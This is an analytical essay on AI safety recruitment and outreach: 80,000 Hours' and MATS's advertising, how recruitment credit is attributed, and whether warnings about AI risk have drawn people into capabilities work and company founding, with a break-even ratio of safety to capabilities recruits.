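80,000 Hours has paid for broad outreach on a larger scale than most organisations in the field. It says its marketing reached hundreds of millions of people between 2023 and mid-2025, and that the $4.8 million it spent on advertisements and sponsorships produced results that, on average, met or exceeded its expectations. But in 2025 it decided that advertisements and sponsorships were too expensive a way to find promising users, and planned to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

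The advertising budget probably shrank even more, because 80,000 Hours kept giving away books. At the 2022 price of about $22 a copy, giving away as many books as in 2024 would cost about $720,000, leaving less than $300,000 for everything else.

The organisation kept funding broad outreach while making its advising more targeted. It moved money into films and other material that people find without paid promotion. Its advisers became more selective about applications, which reduced the number of calls by about 20%, and began offering calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon.

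80,000 Hours seems to have cut back on advertising only briefly. By June 2026, its marketing team had a budget of around $2 million a year, according to *Open position*, a job advertisement for a marketer. That is twice the planned level and close to the average for paid marketing between 2023 and mid-2025. The team was again paying for digital advertisements and sponsorships with YouTube channels such as Kurzgesagt and Veritasium, and it was "aiming to scale quickly over the next few years". Some of the money was to promote a new book, so part of the increase may be temporary.

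The job advertisement gives no reason for the reversal. 80,000 Hours may have become better at choosing who sees its advertisements, or it may now place a higher value on each recruit. It hasn't published what it paid for each promising user in 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether the advertisements did badly or only fell slightly short of a demanding target. The new marketer's duties include checking whether the advertising platforms' figures match what people go on to do. If 80,000 Hours published the results, other organisations would learn much more from them than from the size of the budget.

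MATS widened its advertising more cautiously. Until 2023, it relied mainly on word of mouth, AI safety Slack groups, job boards, LessWrong and the EA Forum. For its summer 2023 programme, it added a Twitter post and mentions on Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels, and advertised more to AI safety student groups. In the discussion under Kidd's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), MATS said it had expected these changes to make the average applicant somewhat weaker. While applications were still open, it reported it had "yet to see a massive influx" from the new sources.

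The wider advertising had not yet brought MATS a flood of weak applicants, but it hadn't brought many good ones either. Advertising widely was less risky for MATS than it would be for a programme that accepts people after a short form, because the MATS application was demanding. Applicants had to answer complex questions about AI safety, and fellows needed to know about as much as an introductory course teaches. Most casual viewers would presumably have given up before they took any of a mentor's time.

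### Imperfect events and excellent videos

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal says that content usually has to be outstanding but events don't. This makes sense, because a student at a badly organised retreat may still spend an hour talking to a researcher, while a dull video has to compete with everything else on YouTube and may never find an audience.

Her claim is more useful to someone choosing a project than to a large funder. Suppose one of 20 videos brings 40 people into AI safety and the other 19 bring in nobody, while 20 retreats bring in two people each. Both sets recruit 40 people. Somebody who makes a single video has a 95% chance of recruiting nobody, so they might sensibly run a retreat instead. A funder who can pay for all 20 videos doesn't face that risk, so they have no reason to prefer retreats unless the videos cost more.

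Most of the evidence that imperfect events work comes from people who enjoyed them and stayed in the field. The Australian conference study found no clear benefit, but it was too small to detect a few large successes. Hosts tend to invite people who already look likely to change careers, so a mediocre event could appear to work even if it made little difference.

### Why the last contact gets the credit

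Many people in AI safety have experienced both approaches. Wu encountered *The Precipice* and a student group, and Hobbhahn encountered *Superintelligence* and MATS. Bergal's team wants to fund more of both, including videos and writing that might reach new audiences, and retreats where promising students can meet professionals.

Selective programmes depend on others to reach their applicants first. In 2023, about 10% of MATS fellows were postdoctoral researchers, and MATS wanted more. It said its advertising strategy relied on other people in AI safety to reach experienced researchers, which they didn't seem to be doing. Films also depend on programmes, because viewers who want to help need something to apply for.

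This makes it misleading to compare a film with a fellowship by asking people what led to their job. Suppose five people watch a film, join a student group, complete a fellowship and start work in AI safety. Two of them would have found the group without the film, and only one would have got a job without the fellowship. The film's counterfactual effect is therefore three people, and the fellowship's is four. These add up to more than the five people recruited because some of them needed both.

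If a survey credits only the last contact before the job, the fellowship gets credit for all five people and the film gets none. A funder who relied on the survey might stop paying for films and then lose three of the next five recruits. Crediting only the first contact would be just as misleading, because the film would get credit for all five.

The example doesn't prove that films matter. If four of the five would have found the student group without the film, the film would have added only one person. To measure a film's effect, a funder could randomly divide 80 universities without an AI safety group into four sets of 20. One set would get advertisements for the film, another a new student group, another both, and the last neither. If the film led to hardly any course applications by itself but many where there was also a group, funders would know to fund the two together.

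### If AI takes over the research

The choice between breadth and targeting also depends on how long newcomers will be useful. In March 2026, a commenter on Bergal's article guessed that about half of the people who began studying or working on AI safety over the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts in 2028, and said people doing capacity-building should already be putting less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

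One person replied that very little of the good people do in AI safety comes from their research, and most comes from helping others understand the danger and what could be done about it. The first commenter agreed that the original argument applied much less to policy and communications, but thought newcomers who couldn't contribute to research would struggle to find mentors and collaborators. Another reply was that bright newcomers don't need five years of experience, because they can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The first commenter accepted this, but expected that AI agents would soon replace people who knew too little about AI safety, even in the job of managing other AI agents.

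Bergal answered that people, even some university students, often start doing useful work within a year of getting involved. She found the argument somewhat convincing as an objection to programmes for school pupils, but thought most other capacity-building would still be worthwhile if very little time remained.

Her answer works better for courses and retreats than for films, because she was counting the time from when people get involved. Many viewers may first need about two years to change their plans, as 80,000 Hours users typically do. If AI takes over most research in three years, someone who already wants to help and needs a year of training would have two years left for useful work. Someone who first hears of the problem today, takes two years to change plans and then trains for a year would have no time left.

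80,000 Hours paused its headhunting service in 2021, when early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. It restarted the service in 2023, partly because it thought transformative AI had become more likely to arrive soon, and so preferred programmes that would have an impact sooner.

Research automation also changes whom the field should recruit. Topaz and colleagues think AI may take over safety research sooner than most other kinds of work, and that additional researchers outside the top 10% already contribute less than they used to. If so, recruiters should try harder to find managers, officials and people who can start organisations. Many of them have had no contact with AI safety groups, so recruiters will have to search more widely. They will also have little time, so they can't wait for a film to change people's minds slowly.

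Experienced professionals who are already worried about AI would be the obvious people to approach first. One person who runs a career bootcamp was surprised to read that AI safety was short of senior people, because the bootcamp already had many who wanted to move into high-impact work, often in AI safety. A podcast about open jobs or an email from an employer would help these professionals more than another film about why AI is dangerous.

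## When AI risk media recruits people who build AI

Warnings about AI can also attract people to the industry, because a book or film usually has to convince people that advanced AI will be powerful in order to convince them that it is dangerous. Some of them will find that power appealing. A viewer who comes to believe that machines may soon outperform people at most work could decide to help prevent a disaster, or could decide that AI is the best industry to join.

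David Krueger, an AI researcher, has rejected a cruder version of this claim, that AI companies made up the danger to sell their products. In evidence to Canadian MPs, published on openparliament.ca, he called it "demonstrably false" and said people were worried decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, though he thought chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to hype their products. Even a sincere warning, however, can attract people to the work it warns about.

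Some readers go straight into capabilities jobs. Others join AI safety and later switch, or do safety research that also makes AI more powerful. Occasionally a reader is rich or ambitious enough to start or fund an AI company. One founder could change the whole industry, and so have more effect than thousands of readers who take capabilities jobs.

### Readers who take capabilities jobs

Ondrej Bajgar went into machine learning at IBM Watson after reading Wait But Why, and later turned to AI safety. If he had stayed at IBM, people studying recruitment into AI safety would have had little reason to ask him how he got into machine learning.

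The surveys have the same gap, because the EA Survey and Open Philanthropy's surveys went mostly to people involved in effective altruism or AI safety. Researchers could ask engineers at AI companies what first interested them in the field, but none of the surveys described so far did this. The number of capabilities researchers who started with a book about AI risk could be very small or quite large.

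Each new book, podcast or video about AI risk probably does little today to speed up AI by recruiting people to build it. AI jobs are well paid and well known, so most people who take one would have found the industry anyway. Companies also have plenty of applicants, and if a viewer gets a job that an equally good engineer would otherwise have had, AI progresses no faster. In 2010, when few people took the idea of human-level AI seriously, a persuasive essay could have made more difference.

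### Safety work that made AI more powerful

Money gives safety researchers a reason to switch to capabilities work. One of them, commenting on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), thought they could earn ten times as much by switching, but said they would rather not die. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, is more concerned about people who never switched. He argues that researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic greatly advanced AI capabilities while describing their work as alignment.

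His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and others saw it as a step towards supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. It also made language models much more useful. OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from one over a hundred times larger.

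Ngo gives other examples. Alignment researchers at OpenAI worked on WebGPT, which let a model look things up online, partly because they hoped this would make the model more honest. Much of WebGPT's code was later used in ChatGPT. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model in 2020, and led the development of a chatbot trained with RLHF.

Christiano disagrees about how much RLHF mattered. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo finds this hard to believe, but he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He complains that people who said they were putting safety ahead of capabilities didn't do so, and that their colleagues rarely challenged them.

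His history may also make safety researchers look worse than they were, because what people published is much easier to find than what they kept to themselves. A researcher at ACS, a small alignment group, replied that in early 2023 its members had discussed several ways to make language models more capable. They published none of these ideas and worked on something else. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble raising money and keeping staff.

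Christiano had been active on LessWrong since 2010. If Ngo is right, early writing on AI risk recruited some people to safety who also did a great deal to advance AI capabilities, and a count by job title would include them only as safety workers.

### How DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began

DeepMind's founders met their first big investor through a conference run by AI risk campaigners. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute organised the conference, the Singularity Summit, with support from the investor Peter Thiel. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes Demis Hassabis speaking there in August 2010 about ways of building human-level AI.

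Hassabis then went to a party at Thiel's house. He had spent a year preparing for the meeting, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), and used their shared love of chess to start a conversation. Thiel invited him back the next day with his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and later invested about $2.25 million.

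Hassabis already wanted to build AI and had already chosen his investor, so it wasn't a warning about AI that persuaded him to found DeepMind. He got an introduction from the Summit. Ngo describes Legg, by contrast, as an early LessWrong user who had given talks on the dangers of human-level AI before he helped start DeepMind, so Legg had at least taken the warnings seriously.

The introduction may still have mattered, since few investors would have considered such a company in 2010. Thiel liked DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else did, according to a *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history *The Infinity Machine*. By late 2012 he thought it was too expensive and too mainstream to invest in further. If the idea really had become mainstream by then, the founders might have found another backer within two years. The reviewer, however, thinks "mainstream" is a bizarre word for AI in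 2012.

The warnings don't seem to have frightened Thiel into investing. He also funded Yudkowsky, but Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports a lecture in which he compared the Antichrist to "someone like Greta or Eliezer" who wants to stop science. AI risk campaigners connected Thiel with a founder but didn't persuade him of their main point.

Arguments about risk played a larger part at OpenAI. In a blog post in February 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That May he wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. In December 2015, Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI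 as a nonprofit.

Altman wrote this before OpenAI existed, so his account doesn't rely on later memory. His writing shows that the danger was part of the case for starting the company, but not that it was decisive. Musk also distrusted Google, and advanced AI offered wealth and influence to whoever built it. A story about saving the world would have helped to recruit idealistic researchers whatever the founders' motives were. Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic*, a short notice of a New York Times history, reports that many backers feared advanced AI "but wanted the power to shape it".

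Anthropic's founders already worked on advanced AI before they started the company. A group led by Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* summarises a 2022 interview in which Dario Amodei said that Anthropic needed models close to the best available to study their dangers, but shouldn't race ahead or build bigger models than other companies. By February 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

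Concern about AI risk was a reason for founding Anthropic, but it didn't bring the Amodeis into capabilities work. Ngo says Dario Amodei had already led the scaling of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Without Anthropic, he and his colleagues might have kept building models there. Anthropic's net effect on the speed of AI development is therefore how much a third leading company sped it up, minus how much its founders would have done so at OpenAI.

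On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (post reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman helped make the decision to start OpenAI, so his account of it carries a lot of weight. His claim about DeepMind came from other people or public sources. He may also have been teasing Yudkowsky, who had criticised him publicly two months earlier, and readers disagreed about what the post meant. "More than anyone else" is hard to take literally, because many people invented the methods and paid for the computers. Yudkowsky could also have been critical to the 2015 decision even if OpenAI, or something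 like it, would have been started without him.

### What happened to MATS alumni

MATS has the best figures on how many safety recruits end up working on AI capabilities. In its 2024 survey, one of 72 alumni (1.4%) said they were doing so, compared with 35 who had a job or internship in alignment.

The survey report's 35 to 1 ratio of alignment jobs to capabilities jobs relied on a single "capabilities" answer. According to a correction to the report, three alumni of the programmes it covered had chosen "capabilities", but two of them answered too late to be in the statistics. Counting all three lowers the ratio to about 12 to 1, although other late replies might have raised it again.

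In 2026, Kidd gave a lower ratio, eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities, based on MATS's career records over time. With about 80% of alumni in safety, this implies that roughly 10% work on capabilities, seven times the share in the survey. Some alumni may have switched to capabilities since 2024, and those who had already switched may have been less willing to answer a survey from a safety programme.

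The ratio of 8 to 1 describes people MATS selected partly because they wanted to reduce the danger from AI. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* explains that MATS also paid much less than an industry internship, to discourage people who only wanted a career in AI. YouTube doesn't screen its viewers, so a film shown there could easily have a far worse ratio.

### The break-even ratio

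Suppose a book, film or programme brings *S* people into safety and *C* people into capabilities. Each safety recruit does an amount of good *g*, and each capabilities recruit does an amount of harm *h*. The total effect is

*S* × *g* − *C* × *h*.

This is positive when the ratio of safety recruits to capabilities recruits (*S*/*C*) is greater than the harm of one capabilities recruit divided by the good of one safety recruit (*h*/*g*).

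At 8 to 1, recruitment does more good than harm unless a capabilities recruit does at least eight times as much harm as a safety recruit does good. Kidd guessed that the break-even ratio is about 1 to 100, with one typical new safety researcher making up for a hundred typical new capabilities researchers. That would make *h*/*g* about 0.01 and the MATS ratio about 800 times the break-even ratio. Kidd added that 1 to 10 "isn't crazy" either.

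The table shows the net effect of 80 safety recruits and 10 capabilities recruits for several values of *h*/*g*. The unit is the good that one safety recruit does.

| Harm of one capabilities recruit, relative to the good of one safety recruit | Net effect |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (Kidd's 2026 guess) | +79.9 |
| 0.1 (Kidd's less optimistic figure) | +79 |
| 1 | +70 |
| 8 (break-even) | 0 |
| 20 | −120 |

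In 2023, MATS thought that one additional safety researcher was worth five to ten additional capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers did things like image generation, which it considered pointless, and that safety had more easy problems left to solve. Kidd didn't explain why his estimate had risen tenfold or more. Perhaps so many people now work on capabilities that each newcomer matters less.

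Someone else in the same discussion made a related argument with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. But that doesn't necessarily reduce the danger. If safety researchers mainly need more time, 500 extra people speeding up AI could set them back more than 500 extra colleagues would help.

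The break-even condition should also count only people whose careers the film or programme changed. A machine learning student who would have joined an AI company anyway adds nothing to *C*. If a programme persuades that student to work on safety instead, it gains *g* and avoids *h*. MATS made a version of this argument in 2023, when it said that most of its fellows were graduate students in technical subjects who would have gone into AI anyway.

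The choice of *h*/*g* could determine whether a film does more good than harm. Imagine that a film brings 10 people into safety and gets 100 others excited enough about AI to take capabilities jobs they would never have considered otherwise. By Kidd's 2026 guess, the film's net effect is as good as adding nine safety recruits. If one safety recruit makes up for only ten capabilities recruits, the net effect is zero. If one makes up for only five, which MATS thought possible in 2023, the film does a net harm as large as the good done by ten safety recruits.

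### What counts as a safety job

All these ratios depend on who classifies the jobs. The three MATS alumni who chose "capabilities" described their work as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", "pretraining team at Anthropic" and starting businesses that would boost AI safety. In pretraining, a model learns from very large amounts of text, and improving this stage usually makes the model more capable. The founder of a safety business could just as reasonably have chosen a different answer, and so could a colleague at Anthropic who tests new models before release.

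The problem is growing because, as Transformer points out, AI companies and nonprofits increasingly do the safety research that universities might once have done. Irving, who has since left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote that technical safety work in AI companies "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He still thinks the benefits outweigh the harms in many cases, but the arguments made him uneasy.

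As a made-up example, suppose 40 of the 80 safety recruits in the table work at AI companies. Counting half of those 40 jobs as capabilities work would give 60 safety recruits and 30 capabilities recruits, or 2 to 1. Counting all 40 that way would give 40 and 50, or 0.8 to 1. By Kidd's break-even guess, recruitment would still look worthwhile at either ratio. But someone who thinks a capabilities recruit does three times as much harm as a safety recruit does good would approve of recruitment at the table's 8 to 1 and object to it at 2 to 1.

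A single job can both add to safety and speed up AI, and moving people from one column to the other also hides this. An evaluator could instead give every job a separate score for each effect. The scores would be guesses, but readers could see exactly which ones they disagreed with.

### Should 80,000 Hours advertise jobs at AI companies?

The launch of the *AI 2027* film in July 2025 restarted an old argument about the 80,000 Hours job board. An AI governance academic clicked through from the film to the job listings and found that three of the top five were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A page on whether to work at such companies was much harder to find. Viewers could go from a story about reckless AI companies to a job application at an AI company within minutes.

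The academic thought it was possible to do good inside an AI company, but that it took skill and experience many young applicants lack. Company leaders want to build human-level AI before their competitors do, and will expect staff to help. Safety staff can also make a company look more trustworthy than it is. The academic had come to trust OpenAI more after writing a report with some of its researchers. Those researchers didn't know that, under OpenAI's contracts, departing staff could lose their equity if they criticised the company.

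Another critic wanted 80,000 Hours to stop listing jobs at these companies altogether. The critic argued that nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence, even in principle, and that safety research at a company trying to build one therefore mostly gives the public false reassurance.

80,000 Hours replied that it doesn't list capabilities jobs at the leading AI companies. It lists jobs it thinks can make a real contribution to safety, and asks people to report any that are safety jobs in name only. It also said it wouldn't advertise a harmful job in the hope that a well-meaning person would do less damage than someone else, because that would be too morally fraught to suggest to a stranger. It said it might list a job in which the average employee would make the world worse if it expected its own users to make it better, but it couldn't think of an example.

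Some people in the discussion agreed with 80,000 Hours. One argued that if companies are going to build such systems anyway, it is better for people who worry about extinction to hold these jobs. That depends on how much influence those employees have, and the academic had the impression that almost everyone at OpenAI who cared about safety had since left. Some of those who left later warned the public, so their time there wasn't necessarily wasted.

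The academic's complaint about how 80,000 Hours presents these jobs would be much easier to resolve than the disagreement about whether safety research at AI companies can work. 80,000 Hours could label the jobs as risky or send applicants through its advice page first, as the academic suggested. It could also give critics evidence about people's actual careers, not just their job titles, by publishing how many of its known placements were at AI companies, what those people were hired to do, and whether they were still doing it two years later.

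### When one founder outweighs everyone else

The ratio of safety to capabilities employees can be misleading even if every job is classified correctly. Suppose that years of books and films recruit 8,000 people to safety and 1,000 to capabilities. By Kidd's guess, the harm done by all 1,000 cancels out the work of only ten safety recruits. But if one of the 1,000 founds a company that does as much harm as 10,000 safety recruits do good, the overall effect is worse than if nobody had been recruited.

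The break-even formula still works, but *h* has to be the average harm, and the founder raises that average from 0.01 to about 10. That is above the break-even value of 8, even though 999 of the 1,000 people did almost no harm. A survey of 500 randomly chosen recruits would miss the founder about 94% of the time, and its results would then look good.

The figure of 10,000 is made up, and a real founder's effect could be much smaller or even positive. If another company would have built the same systems six months later, the founder only brought them forward by six months, and may have helped if that company would have been more careless. One very successful safety organisation could also matter more than hundreds of ordinary researchers, and MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups.

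### Whether to count the companies

In the 2026 discussion where Kidd gave his ratio, one commenter argued that AI risk recruitment had "probably been strongly net negative to date" if it is to blame for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but wasn't sure that it is. The three foundings involved very different amounts of persuasion. Hassabis got an introduction, Altman used the danger as a reason to start a company, and the Amodeis moved from one company to another.

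Habryka thought the total effect was plausibly negative, but not obviously so. He argued that anyone who holds the movement responsible for the companies has to count its benefits just as broadly. Its members had worried publicly about AI for years, evidently out of altruism, so people trying to work out what to do about AI now turn to them. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding AI up.

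Bergal agreed with much of this. She thinks the movement sped AI up too little to take away much useful preparation time, and that without the movement the world would face the same risks with less understanding of them. She funds such recruitment, so she has a stake in the answer. But her critics are also comparing the present with a hypothetical world, in which Google or a Chinese company might have led the field with little public discussion of extinction.

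Her claim about the future is stronger. She expects any further acceleration from AI risk recruitment to be far smaller than in the past, because so much money and talent now goes into AI for ordinary commercial reasons. Ngo, who is much more critical of the movement, cites a figure that supports her. AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Holding back on recruitment doesn't seem to slow the companies either. *AI safety undervalues founders* notes that the leading AI companies still grew two- to threefold a year after an influential 2022 memo warned against building a mass movement.

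Founders and investors are the most likely exception. After publishing his *Situational Awareness* essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund with the same name. According to Ngo, the fund recently invested $400 million to relieve a bottleneck in chip production. That is a small share of all AI spending, but money spent on a bottleneck can speed up AI development more than the same amount spent elsewhere.

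Habryka would rather judge each recruitment effort separately. He worries that some undo the good others have done. His rough test is where they send people. He expects bad results from efforts that send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and good results from those that put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By that test, two films with identical warnings could have opposite effects if one ended with a link to jobs at AI companies and the other with a link to a course.
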